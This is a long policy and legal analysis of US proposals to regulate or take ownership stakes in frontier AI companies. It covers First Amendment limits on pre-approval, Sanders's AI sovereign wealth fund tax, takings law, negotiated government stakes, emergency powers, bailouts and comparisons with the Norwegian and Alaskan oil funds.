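American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop someone from publishing instead of punishing harmful speech afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that closed a scandal-mongering newspaper, and in 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. If releasing a model is like publishing a book, requiring approval first is probably unconstitutional in most cases.

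The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, and it counted posting the software on the internet as export. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code, the readable form of a program, to express ideas to one another. It also found that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, set no firm deadline for decisions, and did not provide for proper court review.

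The ruling never became binding, because the full appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but said that judges should also consider what the code does.

A federal appeals court relied on that distinction in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley's magazine had posted a program that unlocked DVD copy protection. The court accepted that the program was speech but still upheld an order to remove it, because the law was aimed at the program's ability to unlock discs, not at any idea it expressed. To be constitutional, such laws need only serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

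A model's parameters seem to have a weaker claim to protection as speech than Bernstein's program, because they are billions of numbers that no person wrote or can read as an argument. An authority that tested whether a model could break into networks would be regulating what the model does, as in *Corley*. The case for protection is stronger for the model's answers, which are ordinary sentences that users have an interest in reading. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Higher courts have not settled the question. A review of whether a model's answers were politically balanced would be far more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than a test of whether the model could help someone make nerve agents.

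There is a precedent for restraining technical information about weapons. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order.

Whether a pre-approval law is constitutional could also depend on its procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before cinemas showed them, but only if the censor had to go to court and prove its case, any restraint before the ruling was short, and a judge decided promptly. Anthropic's draft, under which the government would need a judge's approval, fits those conditions well. Gottheimer's bill sets a short deadline but does not require a judge's decision. An exact copy of drug law would fail the test because it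 would put the burden of proof on the developer and set no limit on the wait.

The government would argue that *Freedman* doesn't apply. In 2002 the Court held that a city could require permits for large gatherings in its parks without meeting *Freedman*'s conditions, because the permits had nothing to do with what people wanted to say. Whether pre-approval of AI models is more like film censorship or a park permit is an open question. Congress would improve the law's chances of surviving a court challenge by limiting the review to listed physical and cyber dangers and providing a fast appeal.

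### False assurance

Government approval may make people less careful. A hospital that would have tested a model itself might rely on the approval instead, even if the reviewers had looked only at hacking and weapons, not medical advice. In the simple calculation above, this would raise the harm from a model that the reviewers wrongly approved.

The economist Benjamin Edelman checked websites that carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, against independent data on which sites sent spam or distributed unwanted software. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. TRUSTe checked little, and untrustworthy sites had the most reason to want its seal. A stricter programme run by the Better Business Bureau did not have this problem. Compulsory approval would remove self-selection because every covered developer would have to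 apply, but a lax review would still mislead customers.

Approval can also make an agency slow to admit a mistake. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees. Regulators elsewhere largely relied on the American certificate. One of the planes crashed in October 2018 after a faulty sensor caused its software to push the nose down repeatedly. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second plane crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

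Who pays the examiners affects how honestly they report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where companies normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The Commerce Department could assign and pay the FRONTIER Act's private verification organisations in the same way.

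A law can also limit how much approval protects a company from lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court decided that patients generally can't sue under state law over the safety of a medical device that has passed the FDA's full approval process. A year later it let a patient sue over the warnings on an approved drug. AI developers would argue for the device rule. If Congress chose the drug rule, a company with an approved model would still have to pay for harm reviewers missed, and would have a reason to keep looking for problems after approval.

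## How a government could come to own AI companies

Under pre-approval, private shareholders would still own the AI companies and choose who runs them. How much public ownership would change that depends on how many shares the state holds and which rights come with them. How the state gets the shares also matters, because American law treats a gift, a tax and a seizure very differently.

### From a small stake to a complete takeover

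The table lists the forms of holding in order of how much control they usually give.

| Holding | What the state can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive minority stake | Share in gains, with little or no say | Intel, 2025 (about 10%) |
| Golden share | Veto listed decisions | US Steel, 2025 |
| Half of the votes | Block any measure that needs a majority, and win most other votes | Sanders's 2026 bill |
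| Majority | Elect the whole board | General Motors, 2009 (61%) |
| Complete takeover | Run, merge or close the company without consulting other owners | Northern Rock, a British bank, 2008 |

A golden share can matter more than a large passive stake. In 2025 the Trump administration demanded one in US Steel before it would let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share gives the government a veto over decisions such as closing plants, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. Officials could insist on it because foreign purchases of American companies face a national security review. They could not use that review to demand a share in an American-owned AI developer unless a foreign company tried to buy it.

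In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah (2026) recommends that the government hold golden shares in the leading AI developers. He sees regulation as the main reason for the state to hold shares, and compares the idea to the way Britain controlled utilities after privatising them.

Half of the votes usually gives control, because the other shareholders seldom all vote the same way. Many technology founders hold shares with extra votes, which would normally protect their control. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta but a much smaller part of its equity. If the state took half of every class of share, including his, he would have about 30 per cent of the votes.

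### A tax paid in shares

Two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis, proposed that large AI companies pay a tax in stock instead of cash. Polcz then helped draft Sanders's bill, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill Based on Professor Polcz's Research*. Sanders introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the same day, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026).

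*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, describes the measure as a "one-time 50% tax on the stock" of the biggest AI companies. That phrase has two possible meanings. Suppose a company has 100 shares. Under the first meaning, it would issue new shares equal to 50 per cent of the existing ones, so the public would own 50 out of 150, or a third. Under the second, the public would own half the company, which would have to issue 100 new shares.

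In general, if a company with 100 shares issues *n* new ones to the state, the state owns *n*/(100 + *n*) of the company.

| New shares for every 100 old ones | The state's part of the company |
|---|---|
| 5.3 | 5% |
| 11.1 | 10% |
| 50 | 33.3% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 150 | 60% |

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* requires the Treasury to hold 50 per cent of a company's outstanding equity immediately after the company pays, and the company can pay only in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares outstanding would therefore have to issue another 100. *An End to AI Competition?*, an analysis by American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, reaches the same result.

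The existing owners keep all their shares, but each share represents half as much of the company. An investor with 10 of the original 100 shares would go from owning 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If the company was worth $1 billion, the investor's holding would fall from $100 million to $50 million, or further if buyers disliked having the government as a partner. The bill overrides any company rule that limits the number of shares or requires the owners to approve new ones.

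The public's half would otherwise shrink every time the company issued shares to investors or staff, so the bill makes the company match each later share with one for the Treasury. If the company in the example, now with 200 shares, issued 10 more to its engineers, it would also have to issue 10 to the Treasury, which would then hold 110 of 220. The matching rule would make it more expensive to pay staff in stock, as most AI developers do.

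A company that underpaid would face a penalty based on 60 per cent ownership. The drafters probably meant to raise the state's holding to that level, but the clause, read literally, adds the penalty to the original tax. A company with 100 existing shares that paid nothing would owe 100 new shares plus 150 more, giving the state about 71 per cent.

### Which companies would pay it

The tax would apply to any company or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, even if it was losing billions. The bill defines AI business as data centres, computing equipment, advanced robotics, and the development or sale of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the computing threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

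The bill would therefore cover far more than the developers of frontier models. Nvidia sells chips for AI data centres, and Amazon and Microsoft run the centres. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) put the enormous number of "AI companies" first among the plan's practical problems. The wide coverage also helps explain why estimates of the fund's size differ. Sanders's office values it at $7 trillion, while the Washington Examiner opinion article *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* puts half the equity of the top seven AI companies at about $2.5 trillion.

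A sharp threshold also gives owners near it a strong reason to turn customers away. A robotics company with sales of $199 million would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would lose half its equity. Owners couldn't avoid the tax by dividing a company in two, because the bill adds together the receipts of businesses under common control.

Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI business within 90 days. Alphabet, for example, could not put Google DeepMind into a subsidiary, because the bill forbids any entity engaged in another business from holding the AI company. Alphabet would probably have to give the new company's shares to its own shareholders. Read literally, the same rule would stop Microsoft from holding shares in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google from holding shares in Anthropic.

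Ninety days is very little time to split up a company. AT&T took two years to break up its telephone monopoly after agreeing to do so in January 1982. A cloud business that rents the same computers to AI developers and ordinary retailers would be especially hard to divide. If the company missed the deadline, the tax would still apply.

Moving abroad would not help an AI company much either. According to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, the bill would treat a company that moved its legal home overseas as domestic if its former shareholders still owned more than half of it, or if its managers and a substantial part of its business stayed in the United States.

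### A tax or a taking?

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Sanders's bill offers none. Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, argued in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that this makes the plan plainly unconstitutional.

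Somin argues that stock is private property and that calling its transfer a tax doesn't change that the government is taking it. Otherwise, Congress could take half of someone's house and call it a tax. He cites a 1982 Supreme Court decision that a New York law requiring a landlord to allow cable television equipment on her roof was a taking of her property. He also points out that a tax normally raises money, whereas Sanders wants the shares partly for the control they bring.

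Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, reply that a tax need not be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax from oyster packers in empty shells, which the state put back in Chesapeake Bay for new oysters to grow on. Bearer-Friend and Polcz treat shares as a modern equivalent of the shells. The precedent supports payment in kind, but Maryland took 10 per cent of a by-product, which is far less than half of a company and its votes.

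A more recent case about payment in kind favours Somin. To keep prices up, a federal programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent of it in one year. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that this was a taking, even though the growers could receive some of the money from later sales. But the raisin programme was not a tax, and the Court has often said that ordinary taxes, even heavy ones, are not takings. The top rate of the federal estate tax was 77 per cent for decades.

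If courts accepted that the measure was a tax, it would face another obstacle, because the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, except an income tax, among the states by population. Such a tax could not work in practice. Mississippi, for example, has just under 1 per cent of Americans, so its residents and companies would owe about $60 billion of a $7 trillion tax, though hardly any large AI companies operate there.

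An excise, a tax on an activity such as selling petrol, only has to follow the same rules in every state, which is why the bill is framed as an excise on "systemically important AI activity". This approach has some precedent. Early in the twentieth century, Congress taxed companies on the value of their capital stock, and the Supreme Court accepted the tax as an excise on doing business. But the rate was 0.1 per cent a year, and companies paid in cash.

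In 2024 the Supreme Court left open whether Congress can tax the ownership of wealth, and four of the nine justices indicated that even an income tax can reach only gains that somebody has received. The present Court would probably reject Sanders's bill. A tax that let each company pay in shares or in cash of equal value would be easier to defend, and a much lower rate would help. But even at 5 per cent, opponents could dispute whether the tax fell on an activity or on property.

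### A stake the company agrees to

A government that persuades a company to hand over shares avoids most of the Takings Clause problem, because the owner has consented. The Trump administration has done this more than any earlier administration in peacetime. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, by October 2026 the administration had announced 43 deals for shares or for rights to buy them later, costing around $30 billion in total.

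The largest such stake was in Intel. In August 2025 Trump called for the chipmaker's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past business ties to China. Days later he suggested that Intel give the government a 10 per cent stake, and Tan agreed. The government invested $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a programme for making secure military chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026).

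The stake does not include a board seat, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It can buy another 5 per cent if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. By October 2026 the original shares were worth about $41 billion, down from a peak of $61 billion. Those gains are little help in judging whether the deal was a good use of the money for national security, or what Intel would have done with the same money as a grant.

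OpenAI has proposed something similar for its own industry. The *Financial Times* reported on 2 July that the company was discussing giving the government 5 per cent of its equity. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) put the value at $42.6 billion, based on investors' $852 billion valuation of the company in March. Sam Altman wanted the other leading American developers to give up 5 per cent too, and suggested placing the shares in a vehicle like Alaska's oil fund. *OpenAI discusses giving US govt 5% stake* (Rai) reports that he discussed the idea with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sanders.

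Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reported that Trump had already told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public". The talks were at an early stage in July, and none of the other companies had said it would join. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, from early December, lists chipmakers and mining companies among the government's holdings but no frontier model developers. Trump was then considering a stake in Nvidia. He had said in November that he would have "loved" one but didn't want to get sued.

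The main legal question about negotiated stakes is whether officials have the authority to take them. Congress approved the bank rescues of 2008, but it has not approved the recent programme as a whole. Each deal relies on an older law about grants, loans or defence purchases, and some lawyers doubt that an agency's power to give money includes the power to take shares in return. Analysts quoted in Mint's report call the legal authority "untested".

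OpenAI's offer would be harder to fit into existing law than the Intel deal, because there is no grant to convert. One statute lets the Treasury accept gifts of shares, but it must sell them and use the money to reduce the national debt, so Altman's lasting fund would need a different legal basis. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, told Leddy's readers that an executive order cannot create a sovereign wealth fund, and the people who described the talks to the *Financial Times* said a deal might require an act of Congress.

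A court may never rule on these deals, because only someone directly injured can sue, and a company that has agreed to a stake usually won't. Shareholders could claim that directors had given away their property for nothing, but OpenAI's directors would have some protection because the company is a public benefit corporation, which may weigh the public good against profit.

A company's consent is also doubtful when the other party regulates it. OpenAI's offer became public a week after officials asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call voluntary stakes "simply another form of corruption", because the public can't know what the president has promised in return. They expect such stakes to carry no votes, and note that this administration or the next could undo them. Somin also dislikes the method, but considers it "less obviously unconstitutional" than Sanders's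 plan. Lawyers therefore disagree mostly about how much pressure turns a bargain into a seizure, and courts have no clear test for that.

### Compulsory purchase

Congress would have a much stronger legal case if it took the shares and paid for them. Governments regularly force owners to sell land for roads, and the same power extends to businesses and to intangible property such as shares. The property must be taken for "public use", but the Supreme Court interprets that broadly. In 2005 it allowed a Connecticut city to take people's homes for a private development that officials hoped would create jobs. Controlling a dangerous technology would almost certainly qualify, so any legal dispute would mainly be about the price.

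Compensation is usually the market value on the day of the taking. At OpenAI's March valuation, half of the existing shares would cost $426 billion. If the government instead bought new shares from the company at the same price, it would need as many as already existed to own half, which would cost $852 billion. That money would go to the company, raising its value to about $1.7 trillion, and the government would own half of that.

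Buying all of the top seven companies would have cost about $5 trillion, based on the Washington Examiner's June figure. That is more than two-thirds of annual federal spending. Borrowing the whole amount at 4.5 per cent would cost the government $225 billion a year in interest. The government would own valuable assets in exchange, but AI companies pay few dividends, so taxpayers would have to cover most of the interest until the companies made large profits or the government sold shares.

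The price of a company whose shares don't trade on an exchange would be open to dispute. Investors in a funding round often get their money back before other shareholders if the company fails, so multiplying the price they paid per share by the total number of shares can overstate the company's value. Owners would answer that the company had grown since its last round. Once OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, judges would have a market price to start from.

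A strict approval law passed before a purchase could lower the companies' value, and the government generally does not have to compensate owners for ordinary regulation. But if Congress passed the law in order to buy the companies cheaply, the owners could ask a court to disregard the drop in value.

### Emergency powers

A president who wanted to move quickly might try to act without a new law. The existing law usually suggested is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of others and gives him money and powers to expand production of what the country needs for its defence. Joe Biden relied on it when he required AI developers to report their safety tests.

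In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, and Hegseth wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use. He did not carry out the threat. The Defense Department instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

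Nobody therefore tested how far the Act reaches. The government could have argued that it was ordering a product Anthropic already sold, under different contract terms. Anthropic could have answered that it had never offered a Claude without those limits. The Act's regulations let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. An order to retrain the model would have strengthened Anthropic's argument.

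Either way, the dispute was about what Anthropic was required to sell, and the Act would not have given the government any shares in the company. The 1950 version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A 1948 conscription law still allows the president to take over a plant, with fair compensation, if its owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. It is uncertain whether that would cover a data centre or the model running in it. Even if it did, the president would get temporary possession of a facility, not ownership of the company.

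In the best-known attempt to go further, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary in April 1952 to take over most of the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and steelworkers were about to strike. The owners kept their shares, and their managers went on running the mills for the government. In June the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that Truman had no power to seize the mills. No statute authorised it, and Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents that power five years earlier.

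Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the standard guide to presidential power. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against what Congress wanted. A president who took an AI company's shares by decree would have no statute authorising it, and Congress's detailed rules for defence orders do not provide for ownership, so few lawyers would expect him to win in court.

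Seizures have survived when Congress authorised them. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a wartime law, and the government ran them until March 1920 and paid the owners for their use. Congress also gave Franklin Roosevelt power to seize factories and mines during the Second World War. In 1951 the Supreme Court also made the government pay a coal company for losses it had suffered while officials controlled its mine.

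### Rescuing a company that is about to fail

The United States has acquired its largest holdings in private companies when they were running out of money. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, and the government received almost 80 per cent of the company in return. The following year it put about $50 billion into General Motors and took 61 per cent of the new company that emerged from bankruptcy, while the old shareholders got nothing.

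For comparison, 61 per cent of OpenAI at its March valuation would cost about $520 billion. An AI developer could also need a rescue. Several spend far more than they earn and rely on investors to cover the difference, so a developer could become unable to pay for its computers if investors lost confidence. Officials might then step in because hospitals and the armed forces were among its customers, or to stop a foreign buyer from getting its models.

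Both rescues were temporary. The government sold its last AIG shares in 2012, making about $23 billion overall, and its last General Motors shares in 2013, losing about $11 billion. SAN contrasts them with the recent stakes in Intel and the mining company MP Materials. Neither company was close to collapse, and officials present the stakes as long-term holdings.

The owners of a failing company have a weak claim to compensation, because their shares would be worth little without the rescue. AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued the government through his company Starr, which had been a large shareholder. In 2015 a judge agreed that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but awarded no damages, since the shareholders would probably have lost everything in bankruptcy. Two years later an appeals court threw out the finding because any claim belonged to AIG,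 whose board had decided not to sue.

A government could not repeat these rescues in the same way today. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has had to offer emergency loans to a broad group of borrowers rather than to a single company, and the Treasury's authority to buy into companies under the 2008 rescue law has expired. Sanders's bill would also bar his fund from helping an insolvent AI company. A president who wanted to rescue a developer would probably need Congress to pass a new law within days. In 2008 the House of Representatives voted down the first version of the bank rescue, then passed a revised one four days later, after share prices had plunged.

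## Where the money would go

The state's shares, whether it got them by tax, bargain or rescue, would produce money for the public only if the companies paid dividends or the state sold some of the shares. Sanders wants that money to go to every American because of how developers make their models.

### Does everyone have a claim?

Sanders argues in the *New York Times* essay *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI companies built their models from books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations that people produced over generations. He concludes that the public has a claim on the wealth the models generate and should collect it by owning shares.

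The claim about how companies build models is largely true. Pretraining needs an enormous body of human work, and Sanders quotes Sam Altman as saying the models learned from the "learnings of humanity". But developers also paid for chips, electricity and engineers. Nobody has a good way to divide a model's value between the text and the computing, because the model would be worthless without either. Many contributors were also foreign. An Indian programmer who answered thousands of coding questions online contributed more than an American who never posted anything, but only the American would get a payment from Sanders's fund.

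It is more doubtful that contributing to AI gives people a claim on it. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future*, an essay in a libertarian magazine, objects that "influence does not create ownership". A novelist who learned to write from library books owes their authors nothing. Sanders's supporters can reply that an AI company copies whole books and sells a product that competes with their authors. That is a good argument for paying authors, but it doesn't give the wider public a claim. American courts have accepted only part of it. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books without permission, but not build a library of pirated copies. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

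A related objection to Sanders's comparison with oil is that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources the government already owned, a point that *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI* (Gioino, 2026) attributes to the Cato Institute. A defender could answer that governments decided to own the oil. Norway claimed its seabed in 1963, before anyone had found oil there. But companies that drilled in the North Sea knew before they invested that the state owned the oil, whereas AI investors had no such warning about their shares. Even the oil companies did not know all the terms in advance, because in 1975 Norway added a special tax on their profits that also covered existing licences.

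The public has a stronger claim to AI profits if the argument is that AI companies inherited the knowledge their models depend on, not that they stole it. Nobody at these companies created that knowledge, so a society may reasonably decide to share an unusually large gain from it. The same reasoning would apply to drug companies that profit from publicly funded science, and it doesn't favour public ownership of shares over other ways of collecting the money.

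### Fees and taxes instead of shares

Licensing fees would fit Sanders's complaint about unpaid creative work most closely, because they would go to the people who did the work. Setting the price would be difficult. Removing one novelist's books from the training data would make no measurable difference to a model, so a fee based on each person's contribution would be close to zero, even though the model needs the whole collection. Germany and several other European countries deal with a similar problem by charging a levy on copying devices, and societies representing authors distribute the money. A levy on AI developers could work the same way, but most citizens would receive nothing from it.

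The money from a profits tax would reach everyone through the federal budget. The present rate is 21 per cent, so a company keeps $79 of every $100 of profit. If it paid all of that to its shareholders, a government that owned half the shares would get $39.50. A tax rate of 60.5 per cent would therefore bring in as much as the present tax and the dividends on half the shares combined.

A profits tax would collect nothing from a developer that is losing money, while its shares already have a price. But a general profits tax would also reach a bank that made large profits by replacing its staff with AI, which Sanders's fund would not. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has proposed corporate taxes on AI earnings and higher capital gains taxes for top earners. Shares also carry votes and a claim on growth before it turns into profit. Someone who only wants to share the proceeds could do most of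 that through tax.

### Working Sanders's figures

A $7 trillion fund paying out 5 per cent a year would yield $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The U.S. Senate bill would let Congress spend that percentage of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs. Congress would have to vote for the payments, and could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead.

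| Assumption | Value of the fund | Yearly payout | For each American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| The transfer lowers share prices by 20% | $5.6 trillion | $280 billion | $820 |
| Share prices fall by half | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 |
| The fund holds half of the top seven companies only, at the Washington Examiner's figure | $2.5 trillion | $125 billion | $370 |
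| The fund spends only dividends, at 0.5% of share value | $7 trillion | $35 billion | $100 |

The transfer could lower share prices because companies would have to split up within 90 days and because the bill lets the fund's directors put aims such as worker welfare ahead of profit. The more the directors did so, the less the fund's shares would be worth to other buyers.

Low dividends are the largest problem. Big listed technology companies typically pay out less than 1 per cent of their share value a year, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has been paying a dividend. Under the bill, no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares. If dividends were 0.5 per cent of share value, the fund would be $315 billion short of Sanders's figure in the first year.

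The commission running the fund could cover the shortfall by selling $315 billion of shares a year. That is more than four times the $74 billion that, according to Reason, SpaceX sought in what could be the largest stock market listing in history. If the fund sold 4.5 per cent of its shares every year to pay the cheques, it would give up control of the companies, as its stake in each would fall from 50 per cent to about 32 per cent after ten years.

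The commission could instead use its votes to demand higher dividends. But private investors would own the other half of the shares, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the public to get $350 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Meta together earned roughly $500 billion in 2025, including from businesses unrelated to AI.

Sanders told the Associated Press (2026) that "we're not going to lose any money", even in a bust. He is right that the Treasury could not lose a purchase price, because it would pay nothing for the shares. But a family that had come to rely on the payment would lose half of it if prices halved, probably while federal tax revenue was also falling. The transfer would also cost some people who are not billionaires. Sanders notes in his essay that state pension funds own hundreds of billions of dollars in company stock. Any AI shares they hold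 would lose about half their value on the day of the transfer.

### Norway and Alaska

Sanders cites both funds as models, but they work quite differently from his and from each other.

| | Norway | Alaska | Sanders's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Oil taxes, the state's stakes in oil fields and its dividends from the oil company Equinor | At least a quarter of the state's oil royalties | New shares in AI companies |
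| Size | About $2.2 trillion | Over $89 billion | $7 trillion, by his estimate |
| Holdings | Thousands of companies, bonds and property, all abroad | Shares, bonds, property and private companies | AI companies |
| Yearly payout | About 3%, to the national budget | Up to 5% of a five-year average, for the state budget and residents | Up to 5% of that year's average value |
| Cheque to each citizen | None | $1,000 in 2025 | About $1,030, if Congress spends it all on cheques |

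Norway keeps politicians away from individual investments. A branch of the central bank manages the money under rules from the finance ministry. The fund invests only abroad, so ministers can't use it to rescue a Norwegian shipyard, and it may hold no more than 10 per cent of a listed company's voting shares. Governments also follow a non-binding guideline that limits spending from the fund to its expected return, now about 3 per cent, though parliament spent more during the 2020 pandemic. Even with this limit, the fund now contributes more to the national budget than oil does, according to Hill and Menke in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. Politics still affects the fund at times. In November 2025 parliament suspended its ethical rules for selling shares, partly because it feared they would force the fund to sell its holdings in the largest American technology companies.

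Alaska's constitution protects the money paid into its fund, but the legislature can spend the earnings. Residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. According to Sanders's bill, the dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, then rose to $1,702 and dropped to $1,000. Alaska's politicians argue every year about how much of the money should go to residents and how much to schools and other services.

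A later Congress could change or spend Sanders's fund by passing an ordinary law. His payout would also be less steady than Alaska's because it depends on a single year's prices. If share prices halved and stayed there for a year, the payment would fall from $1,030 to $515. With a five-year average like Alaska's, it would fall to about $930 in the first year.

### The risk of holding one industry

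Norway and Alaska invested their oil money in many industries so that their incomes would not depend on oil. Sanders's fund would instead tie its income to the AI industry.

Suppose the price of a typical share has a standard deviation of σ a year, a measure of how widely it swings, and any two shares have a correlation of *ρ*, which is 1 if they always move together and 0 if their movements are unrelated. A fund with equal holdings in *n* companies then has a standard deviation of

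σ × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If each AI company's returns have a standard deviation of 40 per cent and the correlation between companies is 0.6, a fund holding ten of them has a standard deviation of 32 per cent. Adding a thousand more AI companies would lower it only to about 31 per cent, because the same bad news would hurt them all. A fund holding thousands of equally volatile companies across many industries, with a correlation of 0.2, has a standard deviation of about 18 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, but the AI fund would be riskier under any realistic ones.

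The risk may be worth taking. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that as machines replace labour, wealth will go to those who "own the robots". A worker who would lose her job if AI succeeded has good reason to hold AI shares, since they would rise when her wages fell. The shares would not protect her if AI replaced workers but competition kept developers' profits low, so that customers got most of the benefit.

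Reason adds that a company can look dominant and then decline, citing a fall in Facebook use among American teenagers from 71 per cent in 2014–15 to 32 per cent in 2022. Sanders's bill partly addresses this problem, because any new company would join the fund once its AI sales passed $200 million. But the fund would not include a successor that grew abroad.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI proposed its own Public Wealth Fund in April, to give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "early and exploratory". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company discussed donating 1 to 5 per cent of its shares so taxpayers would not have to pay for the fund.

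Hill and Menke estimate that 5 per cent of the six largest AI companies would be worth about $800 billion. They describe Altman's plan as a trust that the government would use up. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year while prices rose by 10 per cent a year, it would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade, or around $410 a year for each American. If it kept the fund permanently and spent 5 per cent of it a year, each American would get about $118 a year. Hill and Menke favour a permanent fund, but think both Altman's plan and Sanders's are too small for the federal government's needs.

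In October, Anthropic proposed a fund that it would own itself. This isn't public ownership, because the state would hold nothing. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the fund would receive 5 per cent of the company's shares if shareholders agreed. The board could add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge* (2026) valued the first 5 per cent at $75 billion to $100 billion, based on estimates made before the company listed its shares. Associated Press' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* reports that Anthropic had not decided who would choose the beneficiaries.

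Sanders thinks companies offering 5 per cent want to "buy off the public". Finance.ua's *OpenAI може передати частину компанії у власність адміністрації Трампа*, a Ukrainian report on the talks, also describes OpenAI's stake as an attempt to overcome political resistance. The companies have reason to worry, since 64 per cent of American adults in a poll cited by The National thought AI was developing too fast. Tech Policy Press dismissed OpenAI's paper as a "policymercial", or marketing in the form of policy.

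The money would be just as useful if a company gave it to win goodwill. The danger is that the payments might make voters less willing to support rules that lower AI share prices. On the figures above, a 20 per cent fall in prices would cost each American about $24 a year under a permanent version of Altman's fund and about $200 under Sanders's, so the larger fund would give the public more reason to side with the companies. People can become attached to such payments. In 1999 more than four in five Alaskan voters rejected a plan to spend some of their state fund's earnings on government services.

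### Would investors still put up the money?

An unexpected tax on existing shares need not discourage investment, because the owners have already invested their money. This is true only if investors believe the tax won't be repeated. But Sanders's bill would keep taxing companies as they crossed the sales threshold, and would require companies to give the Treasury a free share for each one they issued to somebody else.

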